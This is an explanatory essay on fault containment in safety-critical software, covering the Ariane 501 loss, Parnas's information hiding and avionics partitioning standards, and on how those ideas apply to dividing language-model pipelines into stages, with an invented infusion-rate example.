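# Containing faults by dividing a system into components: safety-critical software and AI pipelines

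## What it means to contain a fault

Fault containment is the practice of dividing a system into parts so that a defect in one part does not bring down the rest. It comes from safety-critical computing, where a computer malfunction can kill people or destroy a vehicle, as in flight controls, engine controllers, space launchers and nuclear plants. Builders of AI systems now divide work in a way that looks similar. They split a job into steps, give a language model a separate instruction for each step, and pass short messages from one step to the next. Many of them expect the same protection from this. Whether they get it depends on what the division actually separates, which safety engineers have fairly exact terms to describe.

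Such systems need containment because of how reliable they must be. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) gives the example of a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, although each of its components fails about a thousand times as often. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test the whole system long enough to confirm that rate. Engineers instead measure how often the components fail, argue that they fail independently, and calculate the system's failure rate from there. If the components don't fail independently, the calculation is of little use.

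### Fault, error and failure

The words *fault*, *error* and *failure* are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech, but *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives them separate meanings. A failure is an event in which the service a component delivers, as its users perceive it, departs from correct service. An error is the part of the internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. For example, a wrong line in a program is a fault, the wrong number it leaves in memory is an error, and the wrong command that then reaches a motor is a failure.

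A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Many errors never affect the output, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. Avižienis and colleagues judge whether service is correct by what the system is meant to do, which the written specification may describe badly, so a component can meet its specification and still fail.

The definitions also explain how errors spread between components. Suppose component B uses the output of component A. Computation inside A turns one error into another until one reaches A's interface. A has then failed in its service to B, and its bad output is an external fault for B. That fault puts an error into B's own state, and the sequence can start again. This passage of a wrong value or state from one component into another is called *error propagation*. It usually also requires an internal fault in B that lets the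 external one do harm, which the taxonomy calls a *vulnerability*.

*Overview of Risk Mitigation for Safety-Critical Computer-Based Systems* (Torres-Pomales, 2015) distinguishes passive failures, in which a function stops, from active failures, in which it keeps running but does the wrong thing. Safety engineers generally prefer passive failures because a receiving component can detect that an output is missing, whereas a wrong value in the right format looks like any other value.

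### Fault containment regions

The basic unit of a contained design is the *fault containment region*. *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (Lala and Harper, 1994) defines it as a collection of components that operates correctly whatever logical or electrical fault occurs outside it. A fault inside the region also cannot make hardware outside it fail. Each region needs its own power and clock, and its connections must survive a short circuit to the highest voltage present. If flooding or a weapon hit is possible, the regions must also be in separate compartments. These requirements make it impractical to treat each chip or circuit board as a region, so Lala and Harper settle on the whole computer as a realistic size.

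Kopetz defines much the same unit as a set of subsystems that share some resource a single fault can affect. Engineers assume that each such region fails independently of the others, and someone has to defend that assumption. In *The Time-Triggered Architecture* (2003), Kopetz and Bauer count a chip as one region however many functions it performs, because all of them share a power supply, a ground, an oscillator, a manufacturing process and the mask that prints the circuit. An error detector on the same chip as the circuit it monitors is therefore not independent of that circuit.

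Lala and Harper warn that a fault containment region can hold a fault inside while erroneous data still passes to other regions. They therefore call for error containment as well, with majority votes on the incoming sensor values, between the redundant computers, and at the actuators. Partitioning, the enforced separation of software components in memory, time and other shared resources, has the same limit, because a wrong value can travel over a connection that the designers intended.

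### Random faults and design faults

Redundancy, meaning several copies of the same component, works very well against faults that occur in one copy at one moment, such as a transistor wearing out or a stray particle flipping a bit. Lala and Harper use a figure of 10⁻⁴ for the probability that a computer fails in any given hour. If two such computers fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸.

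This arithmetic does not hold for design faults, because every copy of a program contains them. Identical copies that receive the same input make the same mistake at the same time. If, for example, some input activates a design fault once in a million hours, the pair fails together with probability 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is a hundred times the figure above, and adding a third or fourth copy does not reduce it. A failure of several components from one shared cause is called a *common-cause failure*, or a "common-mode failure" in most of the older literature. By 1994 Lala and Harper considered the problem of random hardware faults solved, and named common-mode failures as the dominant cause of failure in correctly designed redundant computers. They also point out that agreement between copies proves little by itself, since all of them may hold the same wrong value.

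Some design faults fall between these two classes and appear only under rare combinations of state and timing. Avižienis and colleagues call them *elusive* and note that returning to an earlier state and rerunning the same software has proved adequate against them. Rerunning does not help with a *solid* fault, which the same input activates every time, so the copies need separate designs. The Space Shuttle, for example, carried four primary computers and a fifth with the same hardware but independently written software. Researchers have since measured how often separately written programs fail together, and a later section gives the results.

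### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 launcher veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The following account comes from the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The launcher carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software. They measured the launcher's attitude and movement and sent the data over a databus to the main on-board computer, which steered the engine nozzles. One unit was active and the other ran on standby. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it was to switch to the standby unit at once.

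The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, which had let Ariane 4 recover quickly from a late hold in the countdown. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large for the integer and the processor raised an exception.

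Engineers had checked for variables that could overflow, found seven, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's load under 80% and partly because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin made them safe. That reasoning was correct on Ariane 4 for the variable that later overflowed on Ariane 5. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had tested the reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference units.

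The unit then followed its specification, which required it to respond to any exception by reporting the failure on the databus, storing a record of it and shutting down its processor. That is sensible if a random hardware fault caused the exception and a working spare is ready. But the standby unit had stopped one data cycle earlier, at most 72 milliseconds before, for the same reason. The policy therefore shut down two units whose hardware was sound. In the Board's view, it reflected a culture that addressed only random hardware failures.

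After reporting its failure, the active unit sent a diagnostic bit pattern over the databus. The second problem was that the main computer treated this pattern as flight data. It calculated a large correction for an attitude deviation that had not occurred and swung the nozzles to their extreme position. The launcher turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow and broke up.

In these terms, the unprotected conversion was a fault that lay dormant on every Ariane 4 flight until a new trajectory activated it. The unit's failure was its loss of attitude data. The bit pattern was an external fault for the main computer. The main computer's own vulnerability was that it accepted the pattern as a measurement.

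The accident shows the two main problems in containing faults. An error can spread from one component to another, as it did when the main computer accepted the diagnostic data, and components can fail together from one cause, as the two units did when they shut down. These problems need different remedies. If the main computer had rejected the data, it would still have had no guidance, and the Board judged the loss of the mission inevitable once both units were down. If the standby unit had run different software without the fault, the main computer could have switched to it, and the stray data would probably have done little harm. The common cause therefore mattered more in this accident, though that may not be true in other systems.

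The Board also recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, and that exceptions should stay confined to the task that raised them where this is technically feasible. This fits poorly with the usual preference for components that stop when they fail, but stopping is safe only when something else can take over. ESA's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), lists a change to the units so that detecting a fault no longer shuts down the processor.

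### Model calls and pipelines

A language model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its *weights*, billions of numbers set by training on large amounts of text. Given some text, it produces more text, piece by piece. A *model call* is one run of the model, in which ordinary software sends it text, called the *prompt*, and receives text back. The prompt is usually an instruction and the material to work on. The *context* is everything the model can draw on during the call, including the prompt, any earlier messages or documents the software has added, and the output so far. A new call starts without the text of earlier ones, so the software has to add anything the new call needs from them to its context.

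A *pipeline* is a series of calls in which the output of one becomes input to the next. Each call, with its own instruction, is a *stage*. In a *strict pipeline*, every stage after the first receives only the output of the stage before it, so an irrelevant remark in the original document cannot affect the third stage unless an earlier stage passes it on. For the same reason, the third stage cannot detect that the first left something out.

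The stages of a four-stage pipeline usually call the same model, so they share its weights. If training has left the model with a tendency to misread a certain phrase, every stage has that tendency, whatever its instructions, much as every chip printed from a flawed mask has the same flaw. By Kopetz's test of shared resources, the four stages are therefore one fault containment region with respect to that fault. They might count as four regions if judged only by their separate contexts, which resemble separate memories.

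The comparison is limited because software often has the model choose among possible continuations partly at random. Two identical calls can therefore give different answers, whereas two copies of an ordinary program normally would not. A mistake that appears in one call out of twenty resembles an elusive fault, and a second call may well clear it, while a misreading that recurs on every call resembles a solid fault. Only experiments can show how common each kind is.

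### An infusion rate as a running example

The following case is invented and is not clinical guidance. A strict pipeline turns a written note into the setting for an infusion pump. The note orders a drug at 5 µg per kilogram of body weight per minute, from a solution that contains 1,600 µg/mL, for a patient who weighs 154 lb, or about 70 kg. The formula is

rate in mL/h = dose × weight in kg × 60 ÷ concentration

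where the 60 converts minutes to hours. The table follows the calculation through four stages, first with the unit of weight intact and then without it.

| Stage | Its output when the unit survives | Its output when the unit is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the figures from the note | dose 5 µg/kg/min, solution 1,600 µg/mL, weight 154 lb | dose 5 µg/kg/min, solution 1,600 µg/mL, weight 154 |
| Set up the calculation | 5 × 70 × 60 ÷ 1,600 | 5 × 154 × 60 ÷ 1,600 |
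| Compute | 13.125 | 28.875 |
| Format the answer | 13.1 mL/h | 28.9 mL/h |

In the right-hand column, the pump delivers about 11 µg/kg/min, 2.2 times the ordered dose. The compute and format stages make no mistake, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. The first stage's message contains nothing false, since the note does give a weight of 154, but it omits the unit. The receiving stage treats the weight as kilograms because the dose is per kilogram. A simple range check might not catch the mistaken weight, because some adults weigh 154 kg.

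The fault is in the extract stage. Its instruction may ask for bare numbers, or the model may tend to drop units from notes in this style. The stage fails when it sends "weight 154", and the set-up stage is vulnerable because it fills in the missing unit without flagging the omission. If the set-up stage rejected any weight without a unit, the error would go no further, although the extract stage would still be faulty.

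Suppose the builder runs the extract stage twice, with the same model and instruction, and passes the message on only if the two outputs match. This would catch a unit that the model drops occasionally. But if the instruction asks for numbers without units, both runs return "weight 154", the outputs match, and the pump still runs at 28.9 mL/h.

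## Choosing where to divide the system

In the infusion example, the builder made each of the four stages one step in the calculation. This left no stage responsible for units, so the weight lost its unit. Most people would first divide a system by steps in this way. A well-known argument against doing so in ordinary software dates from 1972, but it concerns how easily people can change a program, and connecting it with faults takes some extra work.

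### An index program divided in two ways

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a program that produces a KWIC ("key word in context") index. The program reads a list of lines, such as book titles, and forms every *circular shift* of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title under any of its words. For example, the title "Fault containment regions" also appears as "containment regions fault" and "regions fault containment". A good programmer could write this in a week or two, but Parnas treats it as a large project with several teams. He uses *module* to mean a work assignment for one of those teams, which need not be a separate piece of the running program.

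The first design follows the order of processing and has five modules:

- Input reads the lines and stores them in memory, with four characters packed into each memory cell, a special character to end each word, and an index of where each line starts.
- Circular Shift builds a table that gives the starting address of every shift.
- Alphabetizing produces a second table with the same shifts in alphabetical order.
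- Output prints the index from the stored lines and the second table.
- Master Control runs the other four in sequence.

The second design has six:

- Line Storage holds the lines and offers functions for reaching them. CHAR(r,w,c), for instance, returns character c of word w in line r.
- Input reads the lines and calls Line Storage to keep them.
- Circular Shifter offers much the same functions for the shifts, so that other modules can treat the shifts as a second store of lines, whether or not any table of them exists.
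- Alphabetizer offers a function, ITH(i), that returns the number of the shift that comes i-th in alphabetical order.
- Output prints the result.
- Master Control again handles the sequence.

Suppose memory is plentiful and the builder wants to store one character per cell instead of four, because unpacking takes time. In the first design, Input has to write the new format, Circular Shift has to find the starts of words in it, Alphabetizing has to compare characters from it, and Output has to print them, so Parnas counts a change in every module. In the second design, a programmer rewrites only the inside of Line Storage, because CHAR still returns the same characters to the other modules.

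He goes through five likely changes in this way.

| Change | Modules to edit in the first design | Modules to edit in the second design |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Whether all lines stay in main memory | All | Line Storage |
| How characters are packed | All | Line Storage |
| Whether to store the shifts or only an index to them | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
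| Whether to sort once at the start or bit by bit on request | Alphabetizing and Output at least | Alphabetizer |

The two designs could use the same algorithms and even assemble into the same program. They differ in what people need to know to write, read or change each part. Parnas supports the comparison with reasoning and with the success of the second design in a student project. He didn't measure anything, and he describes his claim that the second design is easier to understand as a subjective judgement.

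### Information hiding

Programmers of the time learned to begin with a flowchart, a diagram of processing steps. Parnas concludes that it is "almost always incorrect" to derive the modules from it. A decision such as the storage format affects every step, so if the system is divided by steps, every module depends on that decision. He proposes instead to list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to give each one to a single module that hides it from the others. This is called *information hiding*, and the hidden decision is the module's *secret*.

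Only the interface remains visible, and it is more than a list of functions and data types. Cunningham's *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas* reports that Parnas and co-workers defined the interface between two programs as the assumptions that each programmer must make about the other program to show that their own is correct. These include limits on the data and what happens in exceptional cases. By that definition, the velocity limit that Ariane 5 exceeded was part of the inertial reference unit's interface.

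A designer applying the criterion has to guess which decisions will change, and Parnas admits that he made a design error by guessing wrong. He specified the order in which his Circular Shifter would deliver the shifts. No other module needed that order, and specifying it ruled out a version that would produce the shifts already in alphabetical order and leave the Alphabetizer with nothing to do. Hiding decisions also slows the program, because the second design switches between modules far more often. To avoid this, he proposes that modules need not be subroutines and that a tool assemble the running program from pieces that belong to different modules.

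### Undesired events

In his 1972 paper, Parnas expects modules to shorten development and make a system easier to change and understand, but he does not list fault containment as a benefit. The closest he comes is quoting a 1970 textbook's claim that engineers will be able to trace errors to specific modules. That would help them repair a fault after it has done its damage. Citing the paper as a reason to expect containment therefore requires a further argument.

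Parnas makes some of that argument in his later work. In *The influence of software structure on reliability* (1975), he distinguishes reliability, the delivery of usable service on demand, from correctness. He argues that designers can improve reliability even while correct software remains out of reach, if they choose the structure with possible failures in mind. In *Response to undesired events in software systems* (1976), Parnas and Würges assume that things will go wrong at run time even in programs that have been proved correct. They call these occurrences *undesired events* and describe a program organisation that lets each programmer write the response to one without knowing how other modules work inside. Reports of these events use the same terms that the programmer uses for the normal case. Parnas and Würges also want people to be able to find the module that contains a bug without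 knowing the internals of many others.

The Line Storage module already had a simple form of this. *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1971), an earlier version of the KWIC paper, specifies that Line Storage calls an error routine when another module asks for a character from a line that doesn't exist. The requesting module's programmer has to write that routine and put the recovery instructions in it.

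*Software Engineering Principles* (Chmura, Clements and colleagues, 1981), the notebook for a US Naval Research Laboratory course, works through a harder case, in which a tape drive reaches a block it cannot read. The tape-handling module detects the error, the file system can tell which file the block belongs to, and only the data system can reconstruct the contents. Programmers conventionally handled this with one routine that looked into the tables of all three modules, which tied the modules together. Chmura and colleagues would instead have the tape handler report a tape and block number to the file system, which reports a file and line to the data system. Their rule is that all communication between modules, including error reports, must go through the defined interface. The diagnostic bit pattern on Ariane 5's databus is an example of what can happen when this rule is not followed.

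They also warn that hiding too much can prevent recovery. A module that reports only "error" hides its implementation, but its caller can't tell whether to retry, use other data or stop.

Chmura and colleagues also treat the response to an undesired event as part of the specification, so a programmer should not have to decide it while coding. Suppose an operator enters the year 1781 on a message. The system could reject it, ask the operator to confirm, file it as the oldest message in the log or file it as the newest. All four are easy to program, and each is right in some setting. Nobody made the same kind of decision about how the infusion pipeline should handle a weight without a unit.

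### The A-7E module guide

The KWIC program is tiny, so it is reasonable to doubt whether the method works on anything bigger. In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems* (1985), Parnas, Clements and Weiss describe an attempt to apply it to a larger program. Their group at the Naval Research Laboratory was rebuilding the flight software of the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft, to do exactly what the existing software did. The existing software calculated the aircraft's position and drove the pilot's displays. It barely fitted into memory, and the group thought it was best understood as one big module.

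The group expected to need hundreds of modules, too many for a maintainer to search through, so it wrote a *module guide* of under 30 pages. The guide lists each module by its secret and arranges the modules as a tree, with three at the top. One hides the hardware, so that a new sensor or computer affects only the code inside that module. Another hides the behaviour that the requirements call for, such as where symbols appear on the pilot's display. The third hides decisions the software designers made themselves, such as the choice of an algorithm.

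The Application Data Type Module, a branch of the third module, is directly relevant to the infusion example. It implements quantities such as speeds, distances, pressures and angles. Other modules can add or compare two distances "without consideration of units", because the module hides how they are represented. Code that needs a plain number calls a conversion operator and specifies the unit.

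When the group tried to work without a guide, some responsibilities ended up in two modules and some in none. Either mistake would be serious in the infusion pipeline. If neither stage converts the weight, the patient gets the same overdose as before. If the extract stage converts the weight to kilograms but passes on the number without a unit, and the set-up stage treats it as pounds and converts it again, the dose is calculated for a patient of about 32 kg. The pump then runs at about 5.9 mL/h, less than half the correct rate.

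The A-7E work is a useful, detailed model of how to divide a large program, but it offers little information about faults in operation. Parnas and colleagues give lower software cost as their main goal, and they call their conclusions tentative because they did not yet have a running program. They do report that the guide had stayed stable over several years of use and that programmers consulted it to decide where code belonged.

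### What hiding does for faults, and what it leaves open

Information hiding reduces the number of places where a given mistake can occur. An exercise by Chmura and colleagues describes a military message system in which the same mistake could occur in several modules. One line of the message format becomes optional for the least secret messages, which certainly affects three modules and probably requires smaller edits in several more. One of the three doesn't use the line but has to skip over it to reach the list of addressees. According to the exercise's solution, the change affects so much of the system because too many modules parse messages themselves, using slightly different algorithms but the same assumptions about the format. A programmer could get the format wrong in any of these modules, and might correct one without finding the rest.

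A module with one secret is also easier to review, since a reviewer can compare its code with its interface without considering the rest of the system. Such review matters because testing alone is hard to rely on. Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990), in *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, count the methods for testing software's reliability and trustworthiness among the most controversial issues of the time. Cha (1991), in *A Safety-Critical Software Design and Verification Technique*, proposed a method that works backwards from the safety requirements to find the modules that affect them, and aims to keep that group as small as possible so that less code needs the strictest review.

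None of this restrains a faulty module while the program is running. Chmura and colleagues state that the technique hides information about the design when people write the program, not at run time. In the A-7E software, any process (a unit of run-time activity) may run code from several modules, so module boundaries do not separate running activities. In the KWIC program, the second design does not stop a faulty Output module from overwriting the stored lines or running forever, and preventing those failures requires partitioning.

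Hiding a design decision in one module can even increase the damage from a single fault. Suppose the code that unpacks characters reads the wrong character whenever a word exactly fills a memory cell. In the first KWIC design, this mistake in Alphabetizing puts some lines in the wrong place, but Output still prints them correctly. In the second design, the mistake can only be in Line Storage, and every module that uses it to read the character gets the wrong one. The fault needs only one repair, but until somebody makes it, more of the system is wrong. A module that hides a decision all the other modules depend on therefore deserves the most careful review.

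### Dividing the infusion task again

Early methods for dividing a task among model calls mostly followed the steps of the problem. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues had a model break a problem into simpler ones and solve them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. In *Decomposed Prompting* (2022), Khot and colleagues used one prompt to assign subtasks to separate handlers. A handler could be another prompt, a specially trained model or an ordinary function, and a builder could replace it without rewriting the others, which makes it closer to a module in Parnas's sense. Both groups wanted to help models solve harder problems, not to contain faults.

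The infusion pipeline is divided in the same way as the first KWIC design. Some notes give weights in pounds, which affects all four stages. The extract stage has to preserve the unit, and the set-up stage has to convert it. The compute and format stages depend on both steps being done correctly, because the numbers they receive have no units that would reveal a mistake.

A redesign by Parnas's criterion starts from a list of what is likely to change or go wrong. Clinicians word their notes in different ways, units vary, the dosing formula depends on the drug, and a new pump may accept numbers in a different format. The redesign assigns each of these to one component, which hides the details from the others.

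| Component | What it hides | How to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Note reader | How clinicians word their notes | Model call |
| Quantities | Which units occur and how to convert them | Ordinary code |
| Dosing rule | The formula for this kind of order | Ordinary code |
| Pump output | The number format and step size the pump accepts | Ordinary code |
| Control | The order of the calls and the response to each error report | Ordinary code |

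The note reader returns the exact words that state the dose, the weight and the strength of the solution, such as "154 lb". Ordinary code can confirm that these words occur in the note, which prevents the model from adding a unit the note doesn't contain. Quantities converts each phrase to a value with a unit and rejects any number that has none. The dosing rule multiplies the dose by the weight, divides by the concentration, and uses Quantities to express the result in mL/h. The rule no longer needs the original formula's factor of 60, because Quantities also converts time units. With 154 lb converted to 69.85 kg, the rule gives the correct answer of 13.1 mL/h.

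Suppose the pharmacy starts to label the same solution "400 mg in 250 mL". In the original pipeline, the builder has to change the extract stage to look for two amounts instead of one, add a field to its message, and change the set-up stage to divide the amounts and convert milligrams to micrograms. In the redesign, the reader copies the new phrase as it copied the old one, provided its instruction is to copy whatever words state the strength. Quantities needs one new rule to turn the phrase into 1,600 µg/mL.

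If the reader returns "154" alone, Quantities should report that the weight has no unit, not just that the input is invalid. Control can then run the reader on the note again. If the note itself has no unit, rereading won't help, and the order should go to a person. As in the tape example, the report goes to the component that can act on it.

Using ordinary code for four of the five components makes the system less flexible. A model might handle a weight of "11 stone" without preparation, but Quantities will reject it until a programmer adds the unit. For an infusion pump, a rejected input is much better than a wrong guess, as long as someone is available to deal with it. For a tool that summarises customer reviews, ordinary code probably isn't worth the trouble. As a working rule, a step belongs in ordinary code if someone can write down the correct answer for every input it should accept.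 Conversion, arithmetic and formatting meet this condition, but reading a clinician's free text doesn't.

Module boundaries also don't have to match the boundaries between model calls. The reader might work better with a list of the units likely to appear in its input. If the builder types that list into the reader's instruction, the same knowledge is in two places again. The control software can instead fetch the list from Quantities and insert it into the prompt before each call. The prompt then contains text from two modules, much as Parnas wanted a running program to contain code from several modules.

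The redesign leaves some faults uncontained. If the note records 162 lb at the last visit and 154 lb today, the reader may copy the older weight. The copied words occur in the note and include a unit, so the remaining components correctly calculate 13.8 mL/h for an out-of-date weight. The reader also sends much less than the whole note, so a remark elsewhere that would change the answer may never reach the dosing rule. Such narrow messages can make a pipeline less accurate. A fault in Quantities would be worse than either. If a programmer entered 0.54 kilograms per pound instead of about 0.45, the system would treat every patient weighed in pounds as 19% heavier than they are. Making one component responsible for units creates this risk, which is worth accepting mainly because a reviewer can check a short conversion table completely.

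### Can a model stage hide anything?

A sceptic may object that information hiding makes no sense for language models. In the second KWIC design, Output cannot misuse the packing format because none of its code depends on it. But stages that call the same model share its tendencies, no matter what their instructions leave out. For example, the model might treat a weight without a unit as kilograms.

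This is partly right. The habit is an assumption that one stage makes about another, so it is part of the interface under the definition Cunningham quotes. But no one wrote it down, so a reviewer won't find it in any instruction. Deleting the builder's sentence about units from a prompt doesn't remove what the model learned about them.

The objection does not make the division useless. Human programmers have unstated assumptions too, as those who wrote the message system did, and information hiding never required them to be ignorant. One person could write all six modules of the KWIC program and still benefit, because the benefit comes from limiting what each module's code depends on. The same is true of whatever a pipeline's builder writes. When the pharmacy changes its labels, only one component has to change, whatever the model may know about labels.

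Replacing the model is harder. It is a likely change, so by Parnas's criterion it should be hidden inside one component. The A-7E group did this with the aircraft's computer by having one module provide a standard set of operations, so that only that module would need rewriting for a new machine. A pipeline builder can likewise keep the supplier's name and the format of the calls in one place. But while a new computer either performs the standard operations correctly or doesn't, a new model may respond a little differently to the same English instruction in any stage that uses it, so the builder has to test all of those stages again. The original infusion pipeline has four such stages, and the redesign has one.

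Builders can also test for unwritten assumptions by sending the set-up stage a hundred messages with the unit removed and counting how often it asks for the unit, refuses to continue, or assumes kilograms without saying so. A stricter instruction may make that silent assumption less common without eliminating it. In the redesigned pipeline, a "154" with no unit goes to a conversion routine, which has no default unit and rejects the value every time.

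## Stopping components from disturbing one another

A conversion routine that rejects every weight without a unit gives no protection if another part of the program can overwrite its conversion table or keep the processor so busy that the routine never runs. Partitioning prevents both problems because hardware and low-level software enforce it while the system runs, whereas information hiding has no effect at run time.

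### Integrity levels and shared computers

Many industries take their rules on this from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that contain electronics or software. Railways, lifts, cars and process plants have their own standards derived from it. IEC 61508 grades each safety function with a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Larrucea Ortube's dissertation on certifying such systems gives SIL 3 as at most one dangerous failure in ten million operating hours, which is more than 1,100 years. Testing can't confirm a rate that low, so for software the level mainly determines how strictly people must develop and assess it. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors, recommends that at least an independent person assess SIL 1 software and an independent organisation assess SIL 4 software.

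Meeting a high level is expensive, which causes a problem when critical and ordinary software run on the same computer. According to the guide, developers must treat all the software as belonging to the highest level present unless they can show that the functions of different levels are adequately independent. The guide lists this rule under clauses 7.4.2.5 to 7.4.2.10, and *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) cites 7.4.2.9 for it. A companion rule covers software with no safety role. To claim independence, developers must document their argument and have evidence that the independence is complete or that they control any violation of it.

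Perez, Gonzalez and colleagues describe a typical case in *A safety concept for a wind power mixed-criticality embedded system*. A wind turbine's controller has to stop the turbine if it turns too fast, and this function needs SIL 2 or 3. The designers want the same processor to run the operator's screen and the turbine's everyday supervision. If they can't show that the screen software can't disturb the overspeed protection, they have to develop the screen software to the same level.

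Part 3 of IEC's standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) covers software, and its Annex F collects techniques for "non-interference between software elements on a single computer". The annex is only guidance, so developers may show independence in other ways. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) quotes the annex's two main conditions. The spatial condition (F.2 and F.4) is that no element may change the data another element uses. The temporal condition (F.2 and F.5) is that no element may make another malfunction by taking too much processor time or by locking a resource that both need.

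The 2010 text is the second edition and was still current in early December 2026. IEC (2026) lists 13 November as the closing date of the final vote on the third edition but gives no result. In *Standards Development*, The 61508 Association says it expects publication in early 2027. The voting draft from IEC (2025) keeps Annex F as guidance on the same subject.

### Rushby's criterion

*Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a useful measure of how much separation is enough. A computer that runs several aircraft functions must protect each function from faults in the others as well as separate computers would. In older designs, the autopilot, the flight management system and other functions each have their own computer. These computers share very little, so a fault in one is unlikely to reach another. Newer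 designs put several functions on one fault-tolerant computer to save weight, power and money.

This also means that partitioning only has to remove the extra danger that comes from sharing a processor. It doesn't need to keep a function running when the processor breaks, because a function with its own processor would stop too. Functions on separate computers also exchange data, so a function could receive a wrong reading under either arrangement. Rushby leaves it to the receiving function to detect and tolerate a bad source. But a function can hardly defend itself against corruption of the computer it runs on.

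Components on separate computers can still disturb one another through what they control. On the aircraft Rushby describes, the autothrottle manages engine thrust and the autopilot manages pitch, but a change in thrust or pitch affects the other. The two systems are not coordinated, so in turbulence each one's corrections can upset the other. Partitioning cannot prevent this, because the disturbance travels through the motion of the aircraft. Two programs that edit the same document could disturb each other for the same reason.

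### Memory

In most processors, a memory management unit checks every memory access against a table of the addresses that the running partition may use, and blocks any access outside it. For example, the turbine's screen software might write one item too many into a list when the next address holds the speed limit for the overspeed protection. The unit blocks the write, and the operating system can then stop the screen software. Without memory protection, the limit would change unnoticed. A fixed memory quota prevents a component from repeatedly requesting memory until none is left for the others.

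The protection depends on the software that fills in the table. Rushby compares two designs. One runs the partitions on top of a full operating system. The other runs them on top of a minimal kernel and gives each partition its own copy of the remaining operating system services. The second design relies on much less code being correct.

Safety standards focus on preventing components from writing to one another's memory. As Cesarano and colleagues point out, DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, asks designers to block "at a minimum, write access" outside a partition's own memory. Reading another program's data doesn't damage it, so safety engineers can often leave read access to security engineers. Language models differ in this important respect, as the experiments below show.

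### Time

ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, gives each partition fixed windows in a repeating schedule. When a window ends, the operating system switches to the next partition whether or not the first has finished. A partition stuck in an endless loop therefore wastes only its own windows. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) states that no partition may use more than its allotted time, whatever the others are doing.

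Many systems schedule by priority instead, which is more efficient but separates tasks less well. WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems' *Checkpoints and Temporal Separation* (2017) gives an example in which more urgent work delays a low-priority task so long that it is still running when its next run is due. A software timer can detect the overrun and start a recovery routine, but it does not enforce the separation.

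Time is also harder to divide than memory when a processor has several cores running programs simultaneously. Larrucea Ortube explains that Annex F assumes a single computer on which two components never use a resource at the same moment. That assumption does not hold when components run on different cores. In the turbine controller, the assessment of memory isolation was positive, but Perez and colleagues found that a heavy load in one partition could change the timing of another because the cores shared memory and a *cache*, a small fast store for recently used data.

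They responded by estimating and measuring the longest delay and by adding a *watchdog*, a timer that resets the controller unless the software keeps signalling that it is healthy. This falls under the rule's second option, a violation that the designers control. It works because a stopped turbine is safe, so a timing fault interrupts electricity generation but endangers nobody. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, so its designers need stronger evidence that partitions stay within their allotted time.

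### Devices

A faulty function on a shared computer could also send commands to another function's motors or valves. Designers prevent this by giving one partition exclusive access to a device. In the turbine controller, the software layer that runs the partitions, called a *hypervisor*, has to protect the devices that the safety partitions use. If the supervision software mistakenly sent a command to switch a safety relay, the hypervisor would block it.

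Components have to share some devices, such as a network connection. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) reports that most partitioned aircraft systems give each partition a fixed share of input and output bandwidth. A partition that floods the network with useless messages then uses up only its own share and doesn't delay the others.

### Data and control

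Components that work together have to exchange data. The riskiest way is through a variable that all of them can change, because a component that reads it can't tell which one changed it last. Messages over declared channels are easier to control. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) describes how ARINC 653 uses a table to record which partition may send to which, and in what way. If the table has no entry from the maintenance software to the flight controls, any commands the maintenance software sends there because of a fault have no effect.

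A message that controls its receiver also couples the two components more tightly than one that only supplies data. A speed reading is data, and the receiver's own code determines how to use it. A "test mode" flag is control, because it selects which code the receiver runs, and a wrong flag might switch off a limit. A designer can weaken this coupling by having the receiver independently check that the turbine is standing still before entering test mode. The 61508 Association asks for minimum coupling between safety functions and other software. Where developers can't show that the coupling is small enough, the other software counts as part of the safety function.

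Channels themselves can also fail. The association's guide lists lost, inserted, reordered, corrupted and delayed messages, as well as messages that appear to come from a different sender. The robot controller design in *Jiao* (2026) attaches a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp to every message between partitions. The checksum reveals altered bits, the sequence number reveals a missing or repeated message, and the timestamp reveals a late one.

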